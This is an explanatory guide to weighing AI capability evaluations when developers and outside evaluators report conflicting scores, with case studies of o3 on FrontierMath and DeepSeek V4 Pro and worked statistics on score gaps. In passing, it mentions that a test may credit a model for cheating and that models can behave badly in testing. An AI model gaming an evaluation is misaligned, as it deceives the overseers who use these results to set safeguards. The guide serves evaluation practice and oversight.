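# How to weigh AI capability evaluations when a model's developer and an outside evaluator disagree

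## Who tests AI models, and what it means for two results to conflict

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as answer graduate-level science questions, find and exploit a software flaw, or complete an entire programming job. The companies that build models run these tests before and after release, and so do governments, nonprofits and private firms that had no part in building them. The results inform decisions about who may use a model and with what safeguards, but they sometimes differ between evaluators. A company may report that its model fails at a dangerous task while an outside group reports that the same model succeeds, or the company's score on an ordinary coding test may be much higher than anyone else's.

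No law requires developers to submit to outside testing, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), but the practice is spreading. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document promising, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. As outside testing increases, developers' and evaluators' results will conflict more often.

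### The parties and what they publish

The developer is the company that built the model. It tests the model in-house and reports the results in a system card, a document on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. System cards can change after publication. For example, OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised parts of it six days later. Their weak point is method, because developers can give few details of how they reached their results, as NPR reported.

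An outside evaluator is anyone who tests a model they did not build. One example is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government. In spring 2026, AISI published evaluations of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also publishes a lot of work on testing methods.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.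 CAISI took that new name in autumn 2026, after the president ordered agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). Its earlier evaluations carry the old name.

CAISI still publishes some work, but it seems to have stopped reporting publicly on the leading American models, where a check on the developer's own figures would be most useful. In June, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models. AP went slightly too far in November when it wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI's assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out after the June report, the second jointly with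 AISI. NIST is collecting comments until February 2027 on CAISI's draft guidance for uplift studies, which are experiments comparing what people achieve with and without a model's help. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described as the first test from Scale's partnership with CAISI.

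METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the three nonprofits that matter most here, measures how long a task a model can complete by itself. The main figure in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of its software tasks and times them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply the curve drops, and h is the time horizon, so the chance is one half when t equals h.

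For GPT-5, h was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

SecureBio tests models on biology, particularly knowledge and skills that could help someone misuse it. It publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also keeps a public dashboard of scores for models from nine companies, all run with identical configurations. Epoch AI works mostly on general ability. It runs benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can give to many models) and collects scores from the official leaderboards of tests it does not run.

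### What an evaluation result is

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* usefully defines an evaluation result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure. The definition comes from a group of biology evaluators that the initiative, a security nonprofit, convened with Concordia AI.

The system being tested includes the model, the tester's standing instructions to it (the system prompt), settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers, the software and tools around it, and any safeguards the tester leaves on. The test procedure covers the tasks, the evaluator's access to the model, the resources used to get good performance from it, the scoring rules, and the baseline for comparison, such as human experts' scores on the same tasks.

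Changing any of these can change the score even when the model stays the same. NTI's example is setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max", a difference that reports do not always mention. Engineers at Anthropic found that on a coding test called Terminal-Bench, strict memory limits on the testing computer could shut down a run over a momentary spike in memory use, even if the run would otherwise have succeeded. Every stage of testing involves choices like these, which is why Epoch AI considers any two scores hard to compare. Common rules are still at the draft stage, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

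Suppose a developer has built a model called Heron and wants to know how well it can hack. The test consists of 20 practice computers, each with a secret file on it, and Heron scores a point for every file it reads. A language model by itself only produces text, so the developer puts Heron in a harness (also called a scaffold), which is software that passes its commands to the practice computer, returns the output, stores notes and lets it try again. The developer also sets a token budget, a cap on how much text Heron may read and write while attempting each computer. The cap is ten million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Then the developer's staff spend a week rewording the instructions and fixing the places where Heron gets stuck for trivial reasons. All this work is elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its best performance. Heron reads 12 of the 20 files.

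An outside evaluator tests Heron on the same 20 practice computers, and Heron breaks into 6. The evaluator used a plain harness with no notes and a budget of one million tokens. It also tested an earlier checkpoint, a version of Heron saved during training, because the final version was not ready when testing began. (Real reports use such labels. SecureBio, for example, has given scores for a "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2".) Both scores, 12 and 6, can be correct because they come from different versions of Heron tested under different conditions. The two parties contradict each other only if they drop those conditions, with the developer claiming that Heron can break into most of the practice computers and the evaluator claiming that it usually cannot.

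Suppose the developer has promised to keep Heron from the general public if it can break into an ordinary office network without human help. That promise sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. Developers describe how they plan to manage such risks in safety frameworks, most of which are voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A score of 12 files out of 20 does not by itself show whether Heron is over its developer's threshold.

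### Three kinds of disagreement

Two parties can disagree over the measured number, over what the number shows about the model, or over whether the model has crossed a threshold.

Heron's 12 against 6 is a disagreement over the number. A real example dates from October 2024, when Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not tell which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are).

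Suppose the evaluator reruns the Heron test on the final checkpoint, with the developer's harness and budget, and also gets 12. The two now agree on the score but may still disagree about what it shows. The developer points out that no security staff monitor the practice computers, and concludes that on a real network somebody would catch Heron early. The evaluator replies that many small firms have nobody monitoring their networks either. To settle this, they need a test that includes defenders, or evidence on how small firms guard their networks, rather than another run of the same test.

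Low scores are just as open to dispute. According to NTI, a low score helps rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the tester elicited the system's abilities adequately. The working group also separates findings about capability from findings about safeguards and about uplift, because a model that refuses to help may still be capable of helping.

The last kind of disagreement can persist even when both sides fully agree about what the model can do. Suppose they accept that Heron can break into small, unmonitored networks but would fail against a bank. The developer takes "an ordinary office network" to mean one with professional security staff and concludes that Heron falls short of the threshold, while the evaluator takes it to mean a typical small firm's network and concludes that Heron has crossed it. They disagree about the wording of a promise and,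 more fundamentally, about how much risk is acceptable.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a risk is a much lower standard than demonstrating it, so two honest readers of the same test results could reach opposite decisions depending on which standard they apply.

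NTI plans a similar exercise. Participants will take one finding, decide what it implies for safeguards, deployment and release, and then trace their differences to how they read the evidence, what they assume about attackers and deployment, or their organisations' thresholds and decision rules. Because everyone starts from the same finding, participants cannot dispute the result itself. Outside an exercise, disputes over a result mix with disputes over what it implies, since a party that dislikes the consequences of crossing a threshold has a reason to contest the result.

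### Why the direction of a gap matters

It matters which side reports the higher score, because the developer has a financial interest in the result. High scores on general ability attract customers and investors, but high scores on dangerous abilities can cost the developer money. NPR explains that when a model looks very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may make it decline certain tasks for the general public, and that bad behaviour in testing may lead the developer to postpone the release. A low score on a dangerous capability is therefore convenient for the developer. A high score can also help, because claiming that a model is dangerous implies that it is powerful, which brings attention. That motive is plausible, but this doesn't show that any developer has acted on it.

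A developer knows its own model better than anyone and usually has more time and computing power to spend on elicitation, so even an entirely honest developer should tend to get higher scores than an outsider on everything, including hacking. Self-interest would also push a developer's general-ability scores up, so a higher score from the developer on general ability is only weak evidence of bias. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that systematic overestimation was rare. That is fairly reassuring, but outsiders can easily repeat GPQA, and the finding may not carry over to private tests of hacking or biology.

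Developers have a commercial interest in reporting low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities such as hacking, but a developer that tests honestly should get at least as much out of its own model as an outsider can. If the developer's hacking score is lower than the outsider's, the gap needs an explanation. The developer may have left safeguards on, set a small token budget or not tried very hard, or the outsider's test may have given the model credit for cheating. If the developer's score is higher, it deserves some extra weight because reporting it goes against the developer's commercial interest, though not as much as it otherwise would, because a high score can also bring publicity.

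The outside evaluator's incentives also matter. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that supply them. The direction of a gap between two results therefore suggests where to look first for an error, but it cannot show that there is one.

### The order of the checks

The first thing to check is whether both sides tested the same system on the same tasks, because a mismatch can explain the whole gap and careful reading may be enough to find it. The next is whether chance or the scoring rules could have produced a difference of that size. If they could not, the next step is to compare how much effort each side put into elicitation, including the harness and the token budget. After that come access and independence, meaning which version each side could test, for how long, and with what stake in the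 outcome.

Interpreting what the results mean for danger comes after all this, because that effort is wasted if the results later turn out to be wrong. If the two sides still disagree, somebody has to combine their results into a judgement good enough to act on. Resolving the disagreement through shared testing or outside review comes last because it is slow, and a decision about releasing or restricting a model can seldom wait for it.

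## Checking that both sides tested the same model on the same questions

Developers sometimes give several versions of a model the same name, and test makers may keep a test's name after changing its questions. Two reports can therefore appear to describe the same experiment when the model or the questions were different.

### What to compare

The first thing to compare is the checkpoint, the specific version of the model that each side tested. Each side should give the model's exact identifier, and a word such as "preview" in either report may mean they tested different versions. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to download and run, it also matters whose copy the evaluator used. Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security. It checked on public tests that the model did as well there as on DeepSeek's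 own service, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

Comparing the two sides' reasoning settings also helps, because the setting can affect scores as much as the choice of model. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini solved 21% of a set of abstract puzzles on low effort and about twice as many on medium.

Safeguards can also affect scores, because a model that refuses a task usually scores nothing for it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the capabilities of three American models with their external filters switched off, leaving only the refusals trained into the models. Someone who repeated the hacking tests on the public versions, which have those filters on, could get lower scores without anyone having made a mistake.

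The last two items are the version of the test and the subset of its questions. OpenAI (2025) scored its o3-mini model on 477 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while CAISI uses 489. The 12-task difference can move a score by two or three points at most. A revision of the test can matter much more. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics test, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores on the two versions are hardly comparable. If a report leaves out any of these details, the reader should assume that the two sides might have differed on it and ask them about it.

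Once the conditions match on paper, the evaluator should rerun a test the developer has already reported, using the developer's settings, and check that the score is the same before comparing any other results. If it isn't, the evaluator may have set the model up badly or the developer may have reported a score that others cannot get, and further comparisons mean little until somebody finds out which. The settings to copy include the prompt. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, for its mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

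The shared test should resemble the disputed one. Matching a developer's score on a multiple-choice science test is good evidence that the model is running properly and reasoning at the right level of effort, but it doesn't show whether the evaluator's harness works well for hacking, where the model has to use tools over many turns.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The scores in this example are long out of date, but the example is useful because the two sides' conditions differed in nearly every way. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, where a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. Most rival models scored around 2% at the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. In April 2025, after o3's public release, Epoch AI ran the test itself and got about 10%.

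Part of the explanation was in OpenAI's original announcement. Dataconomy (2025) reported that OpenAI's published results had included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's 10%. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the score above 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power while answering. The news coverage reported the higher score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote in a comment on the blog post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the o3 and o3-mini announcements each had two very different scores, and that Epoch AI did not know what the higher ones meant.

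Three differences could have produced the gap: the model, the computing power and the questions.

The model had certainly changed. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, that the o3 it released in April was a different model from the one it previewed in December. The released version was tuned for chat and had less computing power for each answer. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI described it as "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed. ARC Prize tested both versions on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of its puzzles. The preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with the limits lifted, while the released model scored 41% on low effort and 53% on medium. On high effort, the released model failed to return an answer so often that ARC Prize left those runs off its leaderboard. ARC Prize produced all these scores on the same test, so the drop cannot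 come from a difference between evaluators.

The released model was tested with less computing than the preview, so the difference in their scores could have come from either the model or the computing. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not directly trained the released model on it. The preview may therefore have had an advantage on these puzzles that it lacked on other tests.

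The evidence on computing power is better for o3-mini, a smaller model with an even wider gap between the two scores. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini on high effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath at the first attempt when told to use a Python tool, and described the figure as provisional. Epoch AI got 11%. Its harness also lets models run Python, so tool access is unlikely to explain the gap. Glazer had seen the model's written reasoning from the high-scoring run and described it as extremely long, with the model catching its own errors and backtracking until it was confident in a solution. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from o3-mini.

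OpenAI's harness probably helped as well. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 39% on SWE-bench Verified with an open-source harness and 61% with its internal tools. Epoch AI's token budget may also have been too small, since Epoch raised it tenfold in November 2025 after seeing models hit the limit more and more often.

Epoch AI says that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas its own runs used 290. OpenAI's score of 32% for o3-mini would be about 58 correct answers out of 180. If the larger set contained the same problems, and o3-mini solved those 58 again but no others, it would score 20%. Epoch AI has made ten problems public and leaves them out of the 290. If all ten were among the 58, the score would be 17%. Epoch AI's score was 11%, or about 32 correct answers, so under these assumptions the different problem sets don't explain the whole gap. The same calculation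 for o3 gives at least 12%, which is too close to Epoch AI's 10% to show whether the problem sets explain that gap.

For o3-mini, the extra computing and the stronger harness best explain the gap in scores, and the choice of questions can have had only a limited effect. For o3, the change of model probably contributed too, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. Both o3 scores could be accurate, since OpenAI measured what an unreleased version could do with a lot of computing power, and Epoch AI measured what a customer could expect from the product. OpenAI can fairly be criticised for publicising the higher number without explaining how it got it.

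### Who owned the questions

Many people suspected a simpler explanation, because OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the problems, and all the solutions except those to a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know the details.

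The secrecy was a serious failing, but OpenAI's access to the problems does not explain the gap very well. If OpenAI had trained o3 on them, Epoch AI's score should have gone up as well, because Epoch AI tested a model from the same company on much the same problems. Access could have produced the gap only if the December version had been trained on more of the problems than the April version, as happened with ARC-AGI-1. There is no public evidence that this happened with FrontierMath. According to The Decoder, Glazer said at the time that OpenAI had probably reported its score accurately, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

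Epoch AI later compared the two groups of problems using another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, and reported the results in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, which is research-level, it did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results are mildly reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro, but the held-out groups were small (53 and 20 problems), and the results can't rule out that o3, an older model, benefited from OpenAI's access.

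In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the test's problems. The following month's revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Both sides' 2025 tests had these errors, so they are unlikely to explain the gap, but they mean neither 25% nor 10% can be compared with a current score.

Current scores are far higher. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, which would be 40 of the 41 private problems. In June, Epoch AI had measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Tier 4 is now too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI has since launched a test of 68 mathematical problems that were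 still unsolved in August 2026, as listed in its *AI in math*. Because no solutions were known, nobody could have given them to a developer in advance.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months behind or eight

Unlike in the o3 case, both sides tested the same model when they evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. CAISI ran it on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, including maximum reasoning. The two sides still disagreed about how far it was behind the best American models.

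CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 on 1 May. It interpreted DeepSeek's own data as showing that V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. In CAISI's tests, V4 performed at the same level as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek's technical report, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, puts V4 slightly below GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning tests, and "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier rather than two. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* cited the same estimate but added that the gap felt larger. DeepSeek also conceded in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that open models, including its own, lag behind closed ones on coding tasks that a model carries out as an agent. The parties' own estimates are therefore three to six months and eight months, which differ by two to five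 months rather than six.

These are the scores from CAISI's evaluation, as percentages:

| Test | Subject | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 99 | 94 | 96 |
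| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated) |
| PortBench | Software | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | No | 79 | 63 | 46 |

On the first six tests V4 is never more than seven points behind GPT-5.5, and on four of them it beats Opus 4.6. On the last three it trails GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are held-out tests, whose questions evaluators keep from developers so that models cannot have trained on them. (A few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions, which is why ARC Prize calls them "semi-private".)

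CAISI got 90% on GPQA-Diamond, close to the 90.1% DeepSeek had reported, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. That makes it unlikely that CAISI had configured the model wrongly. But on SWE-Bench Verified, which both also ran, DeepSeek got 80.6% and CAISI got 74%. SWE-Bench Verified tests agents, so it is more like PortBench and the hacking test than GPQA-Diamond is, and the mismatch leaves some doubt about CAISI's harness.

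### How CAISI puts a model on one scale

CAISI combines the tests with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the students and test tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

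p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model's chance of succeeding at a task is one half when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises with ability. METR's time-horizon curve has a similar shape, but METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person, while CAISI infers it from which models succeed.

The formula is simpler when written as odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI sets its scale so that every 200 points triple the odds, so two models d points apart have an odds ratio of 3^(d/200).

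GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so the 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times V4's (3^2.3). If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time, and if V4 solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time. CAISI gives each score a margin of 28 points either way, so the ratio is roughly between 10 and 16 if the two errors are independent. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI described the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase, which would make the ratio about 14. The tripling per 200 points seems to be rounded from 3.16.

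To convert points to months, CAISI plots leading models' scores against their release dates and looks at how much earlier American models reached the same level.

Scoring models on a single scale assumes that ability is a single thing, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither ability. The score also depends on the weights. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five subjects and, within a subject, to each test. Abstract reasoning therefore counts as much as mathematics, although it has only one test, ARC-AGI-2, and mathematics has three. V4 is far behind on three of the nine tests in the table, and those three carry half the weight. If CAISI had weighted all nine equally, they would have carried a third, and V4 would probably have come out somewhat closer to the frontier.

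### Why the two sides' results differ

DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model. CAISI found V4 roughly level with the American models on the tests DeepSeek reported, and behind on several that DeepSeek did not report. But DeepSeek also published some unflattering results, including 57.9% on a test of factual knowledge on which Gemini scored 75.6%. CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance and did not pick them by their results. The choice of tests explains much of why the two reports give different impressions, but not why V4 is weaker on some tests than on others.

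Contamination might explain the difference. A test is contaminated if a model has trained on its questions or answers, so that it can reproduce answers it should be working out. That would raise V4's scores on public tests but not on held-out ones, which is roughly what CAISI found. This explanation has two problems. First, the hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, is public according to CAISI's July report, yet V4 did worse on it, relative to GPT-5.5, than on either of the held-out tests. Second, the public mathematics tests are too easy for these models to show a large lead for GPT-5.5, which scores between 96% and 100% on them.

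The public and private results differ less when the scores are expressed as odds. On GPQA-Diamond, 96% against 90% is odds of 24 to 1 against 9 to 1, a ratio of 2.7. On ARC-AGI-2, 79% against 46% is a ratio of 4.4. The held-out result is still worse for V4, but by much less than the gaps of 6 and 33 percentage points suggest. Both ratios are below 12.5 because averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks the apparent difference between two models. To check directly for contamination, an evaluator could write new questions that match a public test in style and difficulty, and see whether V4's score falls by more than other models' scores.

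V4 may simply be weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a working program in another programming language, CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult hacking challenges, and ARC-AGI-2 contains abstract puzzles. V4 did badly on all three, whether or not the questions were public, and DeepSeek's own admission about coding agents supports this explanation. DeepSeek would object that V4 also did well on MCPAtlas and Toolathlon, which involve a wide range of tools, so its abilities extend beyond the company's "internal frameworks". That is a reasonable point about using tools, but it has little bearing on hacking or abstract puzzles.

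CAISI's own methods could also have lowered V4's scores. For tasks that need an agent, it used a basic harness that comes with Inspect, a software package for running evaluations. The budget was 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and the hacking test and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, with output tokens counted in full and input tokens counted for much less. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and budget. DeepSeek's own score, which is 6.6 points higher, fits that pattern. Every model faced the same limits, but they may have hurt some models more than others, because a model that reasons at great length runs out of tokens sooner. CAISI could check for this by comparing its SWE-Bench Verified score for each model with the developer's and seeing whether the gap is larger for V4.

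Even so, a harness that lowered V4's score by about 7 points on one software test is unlikely to account for most of a 34-point gap on another. It is even less likely to explain the gap on ARC-AGI-2, where the puzzles are self-contained. The hacking score is less certain, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the challenges and estimated the rest statistically.

The evidence suggests that V4 has a real weakness on long and unfamiliar tasks, which DeepSeek's choice of tests made harder to see. Contamination may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did. CAISI's estimate that V4 is eight months behind the frontier is the better guide to how it will cope with new and difficult work, but V4 was much closer to the frontier at answering science questions.

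### Whether anyone can check CAISI

Critics have also objected that an American agency found American models to be best on tests that only the agency can run. CAISI does have an interest in the outcome. When NIST announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek models in 2025, which also used some private tests, the announcement included a promise that the Commerce Department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". An evaluator could bias its results without fabricating any by looking harder for bugs when its favoured models did badly, and outsiders would struggle to notice this on a private test.

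Of the nine tests, the objection applies fully only to PortBench, which is CAISI's own. CAISI has published only a short description of it. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to ARC Prize, which can run V4 itself. The hacking test is public, so anyone with enough computing power can download V4 and repeat it. Without PortBench, V4 would still be more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on two tests that others can check.

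CAISI publishes its harness, settings and budgets, which lets others repeat the public tests. Its GPQA-Diamond score for V4 also matches DeepSeek's, so it is less likely that CAISI mishandled the model, deliberately or by accident. Committing to the tests in advance prevents CAISI from dropping those on which V4 did well, but CAISI could still choose subjects in which American models were already known to be strong. Outsiders also have to take the commitment on trust unless CAISI publishes a dated list of tests before each evaluation. Publishing the list would be worthwhile because it changes. By July, CAISI's results no longer included ARC-AGI-2 and included a new hacking test called ExploitBench.

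### The same pattern in two other Chinese models

CAISI's other reports help distinguish contamination from weak agentic ability. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and said its coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI matched Z.ai's results on GPQA-Diamond and a 2026 mathematics competition, and found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

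That looks like the V4 result, with good scores on public tests and a poor one on a private test. But for GLM-5.2, the type of task predicts its gap with Opus 4.8 better than whether the questions are public. GLM-5.2 was well behind on public tests that need an agent, scoring 75% against 87% on SWE-Bench Verified and 21% against 38% on ExploitBench. On GPQA-Diamond and the three mathematics tests, the two models were within about two points of each other.

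Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, gives the clearest evidence for this. In CAISI's evaluation, it scored 84% on GPQA against GPT-5's 87% and slightly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. It trailed further on SWE-Bench Verified, with 56% against 63%, and on the hacking test Cybench, with 40% against 74%. CAISI listed no held-out capability test in that evaluation, so private questions don't explain the imbalance.

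All three models could share this weakness, or CAISI's harness could suit American models better. The developers' results that CAISI says it reproduced are all on science and mathematics questions, so the reports cannot fully rule out the harness as an explanation. An evaluator could reproduce a Chinese developer's own score on an agentic test with that developer's harness, then run the same test with CAISI's. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the gap the harness accounts for.

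## Checking whether the gap is larger than chance and scoring choices explain

Even when both sides test the same model on the same questions, their scores will rarely match exactly. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Any test also contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. The two sides may also mark the same work differently. If chance or marking could have produced the gap, it may need no other explanation.

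### Testing a gap between two scores

The standard error of a score is roughly how far it is likely to be from the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The true score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time. For the gap between two separate scores, A and B, the standard error is

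SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Dividing the gap by its standard error shows how unusual it is. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, and researchers conventionally call such a gap significant. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside every score, which would let readers do this calculation themselves.

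DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, while CAISI got 74%. If DeepSeek ran all 500 tasks, its standard error was 1.8 points. CAISI ran 489 tasks, for a standard error of 2.0 points. The gap of 6.6 points is therefore about 2.5 times its own standard error of 2.7 points. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, so it was right to look for a cause in CAISI's harness and budget. A single gap like this is weaker evidence when it comes from comparing two long reports test by test, because 20 comparisons with no real differences will produce an average of one gap that is significant at the 5% level.

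These formulas treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. When both sides used the same questions, comparing the results question by question is better. Suppose again that the developer's Heron read 12 of 20 secret files and the evaluator's read 6. If the evaluator's six were all among the developer's twelve, the results differed on six files, and the developer's Heron did better on all of them. Chance would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶). But if, with the same totals, only three files were common to both lists, the developer's Heron did better on nine files and the evaluator's on three. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

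This is a paired comparison, which Miller recommends whenever it is feasible. It requires both sides' results on each question. A reader who has only the two totals has to use the unpaired formula, which will usually miss some real gaps.

Repeating the test also helps, up to a point. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from which questions are on the test from the noise in the model's answers. Averaging several runs reduces only the noise in the answers, while pairing reduces the noise from the questions. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, on which two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points to be significantly different if the comparison is unpaired and each model has one run. Either pairing or averaging cuts that to about 8 points, and doing both cuts it to between 2 and 4.

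Miller and Wang mostly compare two models. Pairing works even better when two parties test one model under the same conditions, because each question is equally hard for both parties' copies and only the randomness in the answers is left. If difficulty is spread evenly from trivial to impossible, as Miller assumes, two single runs on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would have to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant. With ten runs on each side, a difference of 2.5 points would be enough.

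A real gap of exactly that size would still reach significance only half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two different models on 198 questions, Miller calculates that it must be at least 13.2 points with one run each and 7.5 points with ten. (There seems to be a slip in the arithmetic, and the correct figures are about 12.9 and 6.8.)

All of this assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small. A gap reported as three standard errors would then be only 1.2 to 1.8,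 which is not significant.

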